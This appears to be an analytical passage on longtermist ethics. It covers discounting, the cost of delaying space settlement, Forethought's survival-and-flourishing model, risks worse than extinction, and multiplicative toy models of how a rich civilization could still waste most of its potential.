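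Suppose a civilization would produce the same value every year for a billion years. Without discounting, immediate extinction loses a billion years' worth of value. At a discount rate of 1% a year, it loses only about a hundred years' worth. If the civilization instead survives but wastes half its potential throughout, discounting at that rate reduces the loss from 500 million years' worth to about 50 years' worth.

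Delay matters more, relative to extinction, to someone who discounts the future. At a rate of 1% a year, delaying everything by a year loses 1% of the total value. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then justifies a delay of one or two years, instead of 55 to 108 million. Speed and safety have to be weighed against each other, as in Bostrom's 2026 paper.

Someone who discounts future value may even welcome a policy that makes the far future much worse. In a footnote, Forethought's *Better Futures* series describes two people in the year 2100 who agree on everything except that one of them discounts by 2% a year. A policy would make the next year better by one unit, and every year from 2250 until a million years later worse by half a unit. *Better Futures* claims that the discounter would approve, which is slightly off because the later losses still add up to about 1.2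 units for her. She would approve if the losses began in 2300, when they would add up to only 0.44 units. Without discounting, the same policy gains one unit and loses about half a million.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that his conclusion could survive some degree of discounting, but it can survive very little if the supercluster is what matters. Although the supercluster could hold about 10²⁸ times as many minds as there are people today, a discount rate of just over one part in a million per year would cancel that advantage during a 50-million-year journey. Discounting matters less for nearby resources. On Bostrom's figures, computers powered by a single star could run 10²⁵ minds at once. If people could build them around the sun within 500 years, those minds would still far outweigh everyone alive now at a discount rate of 1% per year.

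Utilitarians usually reject pure time preference because the date of someone's suffering or happiness seems irrelevant to how much it matters. Bostrom adds that they may need some of it if their actions could affect infinitely many people, a problem he sets aside.

### If somebody else is coming

A late start could also let another civilization settle galaxies that humanity would have reached. Robin Hanson and his co-authors call civilizations that expand quickly and keep what they take "grabby aliens." Territory lost to one of them might be lost permanently. Forethought suggests that solar systems may be easier to defend than to attack. If so, the fastest first wave of probes could permanently control almost everything that will ever be available.

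Nobody knows whether such rivals exist, but a rough calculation shows how much they could change the cost of delay. Suppose two civilizations expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If one leaves a year later, its rival also has an extra year to advance, so the place where they meet moves half a light year closer to the latecomer's home. For a civilization with rivals on every side, whose frontiers will lie R light years from home, the share of its territory lost per year of delay is:

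$$\frac{\Delta V}{V} \approx \frac{3}{2R}$$

If the frontiers with rivals will lie a billion light years away, each year of delay loses about one part in 670 million. That is eight times the loss from the expansion of space, and it replaces that loss rather than adding to it, because the galaxies beyond the frontier are lost either way. A one-percentage-point higher chance of survival would still justify a delay of nearly seven million years, or about 670,000 years if the frontiers were 100 million light years away. A century's delay would matter as much as one percentage point of risk only if the frontier lay about 15,000 light years away, well inside the Milky Way. Slower ships would make the losses smaller.

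Rivals could arrive with little warning, since light from a civilization expanding at close to light speed reaches an observer only shortly before its ships do. Seeing no aliens is therefore weak evidence that none are on the way. The calculation also assigns no value to galaxies taken by aliens, which overstates the loss from delay if aliens would use some of those galaxies well.

### If each extra galaxy is worth more than the last

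On a superlinear view, value grows faster than resources, so doubling the number of galaxies more than doubles the value. Whether a small head start is then worth a large risk depends on how steeply value grows. A year's delay loses only two parts in 5.5 billion of the value if value grows with the square of resources, and only one part in 550 million if it grows with the tenth power.

The answer changes only if value rises much more steeply with the number of galaxies. If value doubled with every additional galaxy, for example, waiting a year would destroy about seven-eighths of it, because the expansion of space carries just over three galaxies out of reach each year. Someone with this view would rather set out now with a one-in-five chance of survival than set out next year with survival guaranteed.

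In the *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill call superlinear views "ultra-fanatical" because people who hold them would accept a high probability of extinction for the chance to settle space slightly faster. The arithmetic supports that charge only for the steepest views. Linear views face a weaker version of the same objection, because they imply that a tiny chance of an enormous future can be better than the certainty of a very large one.

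Their other objection is that every superlinear view violates separability, the principle that the value of what happens in one place doesn't depend on unrelated things happening elsewhere. On a superlinear view, settling a galaxy does more good if other galaxies are already full, even if the inhabitants of different galaxies never affect each other. If the view counts alien civilizations, we couldn't judge the value of a human settlement without knowing how many aliens live beyond the reachable universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this very implausible, though they discuss the objection only briefly and hope others will study it in more depth.

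### The same history sooner, or a different history

People who want to speed up progress and people who want to prevent extinction both claim to help the long-run future, but they would change it in different ways. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead distinguished speeding up development, which moves humanity along the same path faster, from trajectory changes, which put it on a different path.

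Ord gives the distinction a mathematical form in *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*. He draws a curve showing how valuable humanity's existence is at each moment, v(t), and takes the value of the whole future to be the area under it, up to the end of humanity at time τ:

$$V = \int_0^{\tau} v(t)\,dt$$

Delay shifts the curve of value over time to the right, extinction cuts it off, and misuse lowers it. Ord names four idealised ways to improve the curve. An advancement makes everything happen earlier by a fixed amount, and a speed-up makes history run faster from some point on. A gain adds a constant amount to the value of every moment, and an enhancement multiplies that value by a constant factor.

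These improvements can differ enormously in size. If space is the limit, making every later moment 1% better is worth as much as setting out 55 million years earlier. *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory* gives a reason to think people alive today could bring about such a lasting change. If our values get locked in at some point, improving them beforehand could guide humanity better for millions of years.

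Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* shows that an advancement isn't always good, because its value depends on what causes humanity's end. Suppose a burst of progress puts everything a year ahead of schedule. If something beyond human control fixes the end date, humanity gives up a year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the much higher level it will have reached by the end. But progress itself might cause the end. The paper's example is a technology that is bound to destroy humanity soon after someone discovers it. An advancement would then bring extinction forward by a year too, so humanity would go through the same stages but have one year less.

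The losses from receding galaxies and burning stars belong to the case with a fixed end date, because they happen on the same schedule whatever people do. Research that hastens dangerous inventions may belong to the other case. Ord thinks people know too little about which case they are in to be confident that faster progress is good overall. He suggests either studying how progress and extinction are connected or trying to advance some kinds of progress ahead of others.

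## Is a badly used future nearly as bad as extinction?

The worst kinds of misuse, like extinction, have long counted as existential catastrophes. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) sorts such catastrophes into four classes. The classes are defined in terms of technological maturity, the point at which a civilization has close to the greatest achievable productivity and control over nature.

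| Class | What happens to intelligent life from Earth |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | It dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | It survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and rebuilding |
| Flawed realisation | It reaches maturity, but in a way that nobody can put right and that allows only a small part of the possible value |
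| Subsequent ruination | It reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events destroy them for good |

Bostrom calls severe misuse a "flawed realisation". In one of his examples, machines that lack consciousness replace biological people, leaving a rich and busy universe with nobody to enjoy it. In other cases, vast numbers of minds are far less happy than they could have been, or are happy but lack some other crucial good. A civilization might also start well and decay, for instance if rival settlers burn up resources in a race for territory. Bostrom thought all of these comparable in seriousness to extinction.

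He also imagined a reliable genie that would grant any future humanity wished for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might pick a dismally flawed future that seemed best at the time.

### Where catastrophe ends

Bostrom didn't say how small "a small part" of the possible value has to be. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and suggests that 90% or 50% would both be reasonable cutoffs.

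Her definition compares an outcome with what people could expect beforehand, which may be much less than the best feasible future. Suppose the future has an expected value of 0.08, on the scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. An event that locked in a future worth 0.02 would destroy 75% of that expected value, so it would count as a catastrophe with a 50% cutoff but not with a 90% cutoff. Locking in a future worth 0.1 would be a slight improvement on the expected value, even though it would give up 90% of the best feasible future's value.

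The border matters because of a rule of thumb that Bostrom called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Applied strictly, the rule treats every future above the border alike. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a case where that goes wrong. Terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, which would make civilization 5% less valuable from then on. Maxipok recommends the world government, even though the greater safety adds 1% of the value of a surviving future and the worse society takes away 5%, for a net loss of 4%.

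Bostrom had said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, with few in between. Cases like the world government would then be rare. So nobody in this dispute denies that a dismal future can be a catastrophe, but they disagree about how much value is at stake among the futures that are better than dismal.

### Surviving and flourishing

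Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, quantifies that disagreement with the SF model. Surviving, or S, is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 that more or less guarantees a future of near-zero value, meaning between −0.001 and 0.001 on the scale. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future given survival.

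To derive the model, start by splitting the expected value of the future according to whether civilization survives this century:

$$EV = S \times EV(\text{future} \mid \text{survival}) + (1-S) \times EV(\text{future} \mid \text{no survival})$$

The second term is close to zero by definition, so it drops out. A civilization that gets through this century still has to get through later ones. Let L be the chance that it lasts for, say, the next billion years, given that it survives until 2100. If it dies somewhere in between, its future is worth almost nothing compared with a billion-year one, and that possibility drops out too. This leaves:

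$$EV \approx S \times L \times F$$

MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change L. L then multiplies the value of every option by the same number, so it doesn't affect which option is best. They therefore rank options by S × F.

The threshold has odd results. A future that achieves only 0.2% of what was possible counts as survival. On a linear view, a civilization doesn't count as surviving if it achieves less than the equivalent of perfectly using 0.1% of the reachable galaxies, or 20 million galaxies. The common-sense utopia scored only 0.0001 on a linear view, so if it became permanent, the SF model would group it with extinction. Forethought calls the threshold a natural way to make the concept of existential catastrophe precise as people actually use it, but hardly anyone would call a permanent common-sense utopia an existential catastrophe.

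MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge the related problem that some AI takeovers and coups count as failures to survive while others count as survival with a low F. They considered instead dividing futures by whether humans control them, but decided that this boundary was even blurrier.

### Two per cent against seventy-two

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) uses an 80% chance of survival (S = 0.8) and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one (F = 0.1) as an illustration close to MacAskill's own views. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8% of the best feasible value. Removing every threat to survival this century would raise S to 1 and the expected value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise F to 1 and the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times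 as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as preventing all near-term existential catastrophe.

The two gains add up to 74%, but the future falls 92% short of the best. The remaining 18% comes only from solving both problems. Ending all near-term catastrophe adds only 2% here because the future it would preserve has little value. If F were already 1, ending catastrophe would add 20%.

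Measured from the best feasible future, then, a surviving future worth 0.1 is nine tenths as bad as extinction. It falls 0.9 short of the best, which is nine times the 0.1 that extinction would take away. A surviving future is also four times as likely as a catastrophe on these numbers, and nine times four gives the ratio of 36. In general, the ratio is the odds of surviving divided by the corresponding "odds" for flourishing:

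$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)} = \frac{S/(1-S)}{F/(1-F)}$$

The two problems are equally large when S and F are equal. Someone who thinks that F is 0.9 and S is 0.8 should conclude that survival is the bigger problem, by a factor of 2.25. The case that a badly used future is the bigger problem depends on reasons to think that even rich and free civilizations end up far below the best.

Forethought also compares small improvements. In the table, an absolute change raises S or F by one percentage point, and a proportional change closes 1% of the gap between S or F and 100%. Each ratio shows how many times more valuable the change in F is than the same change in S.

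| S | F | Ratio for an absolute change | Ratio for a proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

The last two columns differ because closing the same share of a gap adds more when the gap is larger. When S is 0.99 and F is 0.01, closing 1% of the survival gap adds 0.01 percentage points to S, while closing 1% of the flourishing gap adds 0.99 points to F, which is 99 times as much. Forethought prefers the proportional version because it fits a standard method for ranking causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Using it to set priorities only makes sense if solving a given share of either problem takes similar effort, which is a separate question.

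MacAskill and Trammell regard the range from the first row to the last as reasonable, lean towards the high end, and settle on roughly 100 after allowing for their uncertainty. Extreme ratios deserve less influence than they seem to. Suppose the top and bottom rows are equally likely to be right. On average across the two rows, ending all catastrophe would add 8.8% of the best feasible value and ending all shortfall would add 65%. The ratio that matters for a decision is therefore about 7.5, far below the 4,900 or so that comes from averaging the two rows' ratios of 1.9 and 9,801. The bottom row's ratio is huge mainly because ending catastrophe would add almost nothing there, and nearly all the value it could add comes from the top row.

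### Adding delay

The SF model has no term for when expansion starts, but it is easy to add one. Let D be the share of achievable resources left after a delay of d years. With the loss from receding galaxies at one part in 5.5 billion a year, and value proportional to resources:

$$EV \approx S \times F \times D, \qquad D \approx 1 - \frac{d}{5.5\ \text{billion}}$$

A ten-year delay lowers D by about 1.8 billionths. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, the delay loses about 0.15 billionths of the best feasible value. Preventing all near-term catastrophe would gain about 140 million times as much as the delay loses, and eliminating all shortfall would gain about 5 billion times as much.

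To make up for the ten-year delay, S would have to rise by only 1.5 billionths, or F by 0.18 billionths. One extra percentage point of S would justify a delay of about 68 million years, and one extra point of F roughly half a billion years. The point of F is worth more because F is much lower than S, so one point raises it by a tenth, compared with an eightieth for S.

All of this assumes that waiting does not change S or F. If dangerous technologies spread or one group entrenches its power during a decade of waiting, S or F could fall by far more than a few billionths, and that loss would far outweigh the lost galaxies. Bostrom noted that a civilization needs billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually hold, so how efficiently it uses them much later matters more than how much value it produces at the start.

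### Which worlds need saving?

Multiplying S by F suggests that a world saved from catastrophe is as good as any other surviving world. Trammell questioned this in 2018, and Forethought works through an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run world, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. These average to an F of 10% and a risk of 20%, the same as in MacAskill's illustration.

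Now suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Of the 20% chance of catastrophe, 19 percentage points come from the badly run world and one from the well-run world. The saved world therefore has a 95% chance of being badly run, and the expected F in saved worlds is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. This makes preventing catastrophe worth about a fifth as much as in the simple calculation. Ending all near-term risk would add 0.38% of the best feasible value instead of 2%, and the ratio would rise from 36 to about 185.

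The size of the correction depends on how strongly risk and quality are correlated. If the risk were 25% in the badly run world and 15% in the well-run one, F in saved worlds would be 7.75%, not much below 10%. The correction also depends on the cause of the catastrophe. A careless society is more likely to destroy itself in a war, but an asteroid is as likely to head for a well-run world as a badly run one.

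MacAskill and Trammell also describe a case that goes the other way. Nobody knows how much capability a given amount of computation could ultimately produce. If it could produce a great deal, AI systems will probably become dangerous quickly, so the risk of AI takeover is high, but a civilization could also create more value with each computation. So people who prevent an AI takeover are more likely to live in a world with an unusually valuable future. MacAskill and Trammell think the point about badly run worlds is stronger because they doubt that the factors in this second case are very closely linked, but they call the matter debatable.

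They see no similar reason to think that successful work on flourishing mostly improves worlds that were going to die anyway.

### If the danger doesn't end

A dangerous century may also be followed by other dangerous centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think existential risk is high should, for that very reason, put a lower value on reducing it. In his simplest model, every century is worth the same amount, v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in each one. The expected value of the future is:

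$$V = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If the risk is 20% in every century and each century has the same value v, the expected value of the future is only 4v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds fv, so even eliminating it adds just one century's worth of value, because the risk in later centuries remains. The gain is larger if each century is worth more than the one before. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds 4.5 times the value of the present century.

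Reducing risk becomes much more valuable if humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by safety. If the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls from 20% to 0.01%, the same reduction is worth 160 centuries. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the reduction is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that safety is near because he expects later technologies to be even more destructive than today's. He doesn't address the possibility that advanced AI could end the danger, for example by putting civilization under the control of one manager.

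His argument lowers the value of survival but doesn't change the ratio between survival and flourishing. If the risk in his simplest model is 20% per century and each century achieves a tenth of what it could, ending this century's risk adds v. Bringing every century up to its best raises the value of the future from 4v to 40v, a gain of 36v, so the ratio is again 36. Later risk shrinks both gains by the same factor, which is why Forethought could drop L.

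The match depends on the improvement lasting as long as civilization does. If resources were used better for only one century, that would add only 7.2v. The ratio also rises if Trammell's point extends to later centuries. A world that nearly went extinct this century may well face high risk in the next, so L would be lower in the worlds that people save.

In Thorstad's simplest model, a civilization would also almost certainly not last long enough to use cosmic resources. At a constant existential risk of 20% a century, its chance of lasting even a million years is about one in 10⁹⁶⁹. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years would require the risk to stay around one or two in a million per century. Anyone who worries about how a civilization will use distant galaxies is therefore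 assuming that the danger ends fairly soon.

### If someone else inherits the resources

Human extinction may not be the total loss assumed so far, because Earth may stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years and another intelligent species could evolve. Forethought thinks nonhuman life would more likely than not develop a civilization if only *Homo sapiens* died out. Bostrom called this "very far from certain". He noted that many catastrophes would also kill the great apes, and that a successor might be intelligent but lack the qualities people value.

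If Forethought is right, 0.8 is too low for S, because a pandemic that killed only humans would leave a good chance of a future on a cosmic scale. Suppose that half of the 20% risk comes from such catastrophes, and that in six out of ten of them a successor does as well as humans would have. S then rises from 0.8 to 0.86, and ending the remaining risk adds 1.4% of the best feasible value instead of 2%. The ratio rises from 36 to about 55. The successors would start late, but on Ord's estimates a billion-year delay loses only about 20% of the reachable galaxies.

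Aliens complicate the comparison more. Forethought puts the chance that they would settle this part of the universe, if nobody from Earth did, at about even. The SF model measures the difference that life from Earth makes, so whatever aliens would have achieved with the same resources has to come off the total. Let f be the expected value of humanity's future before considering aliens, f* the value of the best feasible one, and A the fraction of humanity's resources that aliens would use if humans weren't there. Assume that the two civilizations split contested resources evenly, use them equally well on average, and produce value in proportion to them. Forethought gives:

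$$F = \frac{f - fA/2}{f^* - fA/2}$$

When f/f* is 0.1 and A is 0.5, F falls from 10% to 7.7% and the ratio rises from 36 to 48. The formula seems to subtract what aliens lose to humanity but not what humanity loses to aliens. Subtracting both lowers F to 6.9% and raises the ratio to 54, which strengthens Forethought's conclusion.

If aliens exist, the SF model's definition of survival also has a flaw. An AI system that took over Earth and filled the galaxies with worthless structures would keep out aliens who might have used those galaxies well. Its effect on the universe would be far below zero. The SF model defines survival as any future whose value isn't close to zero, so this disaster would count as survival. Forethought addresses this by measuring value from a new baseline, a future in which non-conscious AI systems spread through space pursuing a worthless goal.

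### Futures worse than extinction

A future can be worth far less than zero even if there are no aliens to displace. In the SF model, "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, lower F but don't change S. An F of 0.1 might therefore mean that every surviving future is worth 0.1, or that half are worth 0.3 and the other half are worth −0.1, which is worse than extinction. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive on average. If it were negative, making survival more likely would do harm.

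Saving a particular world could be bad even if the average F is positive. If F in the badly run world were −3% instead of 1%, the average over both worlds would still be 8%, but the average over saved worlds would be −1.9%. Bostrom likewise denied that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, since one might prevent a worse one.

Greaves lists several reasons why people doubt that extinction would be bad. Some doubt it because, on person-affecting views, it may be little loss if future people never exist. Others think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better off without them. She adds that views giving very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to imply that early extinction would be bad, citing the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Andreas Mogensen. Much depends on how strong the priority is. In a footnote to the Forethought series, MacAskill estimates,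 based on draft work, that bad things should get about four to ten times as much weight as good ones. With a weight of four, a future is worse than extinction if it contains more than a quarter as much suffering as happiness; with a weight of ten, the threshold is a tenth.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, reaches a troubling conclusion by considering attitudes to risk. He considers four futures: a long happy one, a long mediocre one (or a shorter happy one), extinction within a century, and a long miserable one in which most people may be enslaved to a small oligarchy. A donor can do nothing, give to the Happy Future Fund, which tries to secure the long happy future, or give to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end for humanity.

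Pettigrew's crucial assumption is that the Happy Future Fund sometimes secures a long future but not a happy one. For every six units of probability it takes from extinction, it adds three to the long happy future, two to the mediocre one and one to the miserable one. The Quiet End Foundation adds six units to extinction and takes two from each of the three long futures. On plausible values, ordinary expected utility favours the Happy Future Fund.

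But Pettigrew rejects expected utility theory as an account of rational choice. He describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Under expected utility theory she should take the gamble, which averages 50 species, yet choosing the sure 49 seems reasonable. Pettigrew follows the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose theory allows people to give extra weight to worse outcomes. In a simple version, an option's value is its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Sheila's gamble is then worth only 25 species.

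The table applies both rules to Pettigrew's funds. It values the four futures at 1, 0.1, 0 and −1, with starting probabilities of 10%, 40%, 49% and 1%. Those values are only illustrative. The last row adds a fund to Pettigrew's options, which moves two units of probability from the miserable future to the mediocre one. Gains are per unit of probability.

| Donation | Expected utility | Risk-averse rule |
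|---|---|---|
| Quiet End Foundation | −0.2 | +3.2 |
| Happy Future Fund | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| Fund that only prevents misery | +2.2 | +4.2 |

Risk aversion reverses the ranking of Pettigrew's two charities because it gives so much weight to the small extra chance of a miserable future. Pettigrew argues that moral choices should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious. He therefore takes the reversal seriously, though he then looks for ways to resist it.

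The reversal depends on the starting probabilities. If the long happy future had an 80% chance, the mediocre future 10% and extinction 9%, the Happy Future Fund would beat the Quiet End Foundation by 3.2 to 0.4 even on the risk-averse rule. The reversal can also happen without any risk aversion. If the miserable future were worth −4, as a weight of four on suffering might suggest, expected utility alone would favour the Quiet End Foundation over the Happy Future Fund.

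In all these cases, the fund that only prevents misery does at least as well as either of the others. So fear of a terrible future is a better reason to work on how a surviving civilization would treat people than to want humanity to end.

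## How could a rich and free civilization waste most of its resources?

Moorhouse and MacAskill are mainly interested in how a surviving civilization could go wrong without much misery, though misery is the most obvious way to fail. Their common-sense utopia, the society of a hundred billion very happy people introduced earlier, has almost none. People can do nearly anything that doesn't harm others, and they can join whichever culture suits them. They bargain instead of fighting wars, science advances without endangering anyone, and Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and digital minds suffer very little.

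Moorhouse and MacAskill think that this society may still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is feasible. If each of the 10²² reachable stars could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, as Bostrom assumed, the reachable universe could hold 10³² people at once. A hundred billion people is 10⁻²¹ of that. Their illustrative table gives the common-sense utopia a score of 0.0001, which is far too high if value rises in proportion to the number of happy lives.

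MacAskill and Moorhouse feel strongly drawn to a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of a best-case future, but they conclude that this feeling is mistaken. They discuss this in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a forum summary of their essay (finm is Moorhouse's username).

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue partly from history. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and many of them saw nothing wrong with these practices. The two argue that, by the standards of almost every moral outlook, there is a disaster of similar size today. A cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of preventable diseases, an opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million abortions a year, and many religious people see most of humanity following the wrong faith. The suffering of farmed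 animals alone may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the past few centuries.

These examples show that large moral mistakes are common and easy to overlook. But they don't show that such mistakes would persist in a society without scarcity, where poverty and disease would probably disappear. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore look for mistakes that wealth and freedom wouldn't fix.

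### Errors that leave everybody content

A civilization could stay small and never leave the solar system. Nobody living there would be worse off, so nobody would have a reason to complain. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, this would lose almost all possible value. On other views, settlement itself would be the loss. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives a probability of about 70% that settling space would increase total suffering. That estimate ignores happiness, so it is decisive only for people who think happiness can't make up for suffering.

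A civilization that spreads out has to choose how many people to have. Suppose a given stock of resources can support either a million people with a wellbeing of 100 each or a billion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. On the total view, the small population scores 100 million and the large one a billion, so choosing the small one wastes nine tenths of the value. Critical-level views count only each person's wellbeing above some positive threshold and subtract any shortfall below it. With a threshold of 5, the small population scores 95 million and the large one minus 4 billion, which makes the large one worse than an empty universe.

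The length of lives matters in a similar way. If a person's lifetime wellbeing grows with the square root of how long they live, a 10,000-year life is worth 100 times as much as a one-year life, while 10,000 one-year lives are worth 10,000 times as much. A total utilitarian would then think a society of nearly immortal people wastes 99% of its potential. On a critical-level view, short lives may fall below the threshold for adding value even if they are happy, and in that case a universe full of them would have negative value.

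People may also fill the universe with the wrong kind of beings. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect how well a life goes, while objective-list theorists also count things like knowledge and friendship. They rarely disagree about practical matters today because health, money and education improve lives on both views. But a civilization that can design minds could build beings that feel constant bliss and have no knowledge or friendships. Objective-list theorists might see almost no value in a galaxy of these beings, while hedonists might see a galaxy of scholars and friends as a terrible waste of the same matter.

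The legal status of these minds also affects the outcome if they run on computers. If people own them like software, they may live much worse lives than they could have, which is a loss on any view that counts their welfare. Giving them full voting rights might soon let them outnumber all other voters, because people can copy them quickly. On the view that distinctively human values matter most, nearly all the value of the future would then be lost through a fair election.

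A civilization could also spend its resources too early because it discounts the future. Sandberg and colleagues estimated that waiting about 270 billion years for space to cool would allow 300 million times as much computation per unit of energy. That gain is worth the wait only to someone with a discount rate below about seven billionths of a percent per year:

$$\frac{\ln(3\times10^{8})}{2.7\times10^{11}\ \text{years}} \approx 7\times10^{-11}\ \text{per year}$$

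With any higher discount rate, a civilization would use its energy at once and get one part in 300 million of what it could have had by waiting. Someone who thinks that later lives matter less would call the patient civilization the wasteful one. This is the least certain of these losses, since Bennett and colleagues argue that sleeping until the universe is colder gains nothing while so much order is left to use.

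A civilization can also make a mistake in how it divides up space. If galaxies belong to whoever reaches them first, a few people who are unusually willing and able to grab them may end up with nearly everything. On views that value moral diversity or equality, that would be a serious loss. Equal shares avoid this problem but lead to the squandering described earlier. Dividing 20 billion galaxies among today's population would give each person about two and a half, and most people have no plans for that much. On views that care about the total amount of good, it would then be better to give more galaxies to people with good uses for them.

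Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know which of these views is right, but they argue that there is often no safe choice that would do well on all of them. They add that people may underrate the danger because a slightly better world always looks nearly ideal from outside. Those who reach it adjust, as people do within a few months of a pay rise, and notice what is still missing, though they may not notice if they have redesigned themselves or their children to be satisfied.

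### Value as a product

One wrong choice ruins a future only if the other good things can't make up for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future is often the product of several factors. On the total view, which multiplies population by average wellbeing, a vast population with average wellbeing near zero has almost no value. On other views, happiness, freedom and diversity may multiply each other, so a world of happy, free clones falls far short of the best future, as does a world of happy, diverse people without freedom.

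Their toy model multiplies several factors together. Each is independent of the others and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average value of the future is:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 0.031$$

A future better than 75% of others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% is worth 0.48. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile and is worth about 0.64. The average future achieves about 5% of that value. Half of all futures achieve less than 1.5% of it, and only about one in 160 is mostly great.

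A single failure does more damage than several small shortfalls. If a civilization scores 0.82 on all five factors, its future is worth 58% of the best feasible one. If it scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth, its average score is the same, but its future is worth 16%. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the second civilization to someone whose life is going wonderfully apart from severe depression.

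The analogy makes multiplying the factors plausible for some goods but doesn't prove that it's right, and the result depends heavily on it. If the value of the future were the average of the five factors instead of their product, the average future would be worth about 55% of the best feasible one and would count as mostly great. The result also depends on how badly each factor can go. If a rich and free society never did very badly on any factor, so that each was equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1, the average future would be worth about 29% of the best feasible one, even with multiplication.

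This result also depends on the five factors being independent. If they always took the same value, because they all depended on how wisely the society made its decisions, their average would still be one half, but the average of their product would rise to 1/6, since high values would multiply other high values. The best feasible future would be worth almost exactly 1, so the average future would achieve 17% of the best feasible value instead of 5%. About 13% of futures would be mostly great.

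No factor is better on average in this version. Moorhouse made the same point in the discussion of MacAskill and finm, quoting a later part of the *Better Futures* series. Perfect correlation and independence are both unrealistic. A society that argues openly and acts on the results would probably make better choices about both population and digital minds, while a dictator with strange tastes would probably get both wrong. The true figure in this model should lie between 5% and 17%, so most of the value goes unrealized even at the optimistic end.

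The number of factors is the other input that nobody knows. The table keeps them independent and varies how many there are.

| Number of factors | Average future, as a share of the best feasible | Median future, as a share of the best feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.06% |
| 20 | 0.16% | 0.0005% |
| 100 | 10% | less than one part in 100 trillion |

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that if there were hundreds of factors, the average future could be about 10⁻²⁰ as good as a near-best one, which would make work on anything but flourishing look pointless. With 66 factors, the average is already that low compared with a perfect future. But the "best feasible" future, defined as the 99.99th percentile, gets worse as factors are added. With 100 factors, about 99.9% of the expected value comes from the fewer than one in 10,000 futures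 that are better than it. The average then rises back to 10% of the "best feasible" future, although nearly every future is worthless by comparison. One reader of the forum summary asked whether something like this could happen in the top 0.01% of futures. It can, and the scale is then no longer a useful guide.

Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the same discussion. If value is so fragile, people who fix one factor will still get many others wrong. Even if they raised the value of the future tenfold, from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum, it would still be almost nothing. Far more is at stake in worlds where better knowledge, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically. MacAskill agreed that this would be true with 100 factors but thought it might not be with five. He also suggested looking for worlds that have got all but one factor right. In the five-factor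 model, making one factor perfect adds 0.03 on average if the rest are unknown, but 0.5 if the other four are already perfect.

### Would people aim at the good?

The toy model describes a civilization that isn't aiming for a particular future, but people can also achieve unlikely outcomes on purpose. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) therefore examines whether most people with power would come to hold accurate moral views and want to act on them. Some readers of its drafts were so confident of this that they expected even a world dictator to have a good chance of producing a mostly-great future.

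Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but Forethought argues that this doesn't show that people share ultimate aims, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology can supply pure pleasure or pure satisfaction of desires directly, people with different ultimate aims will want different things. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

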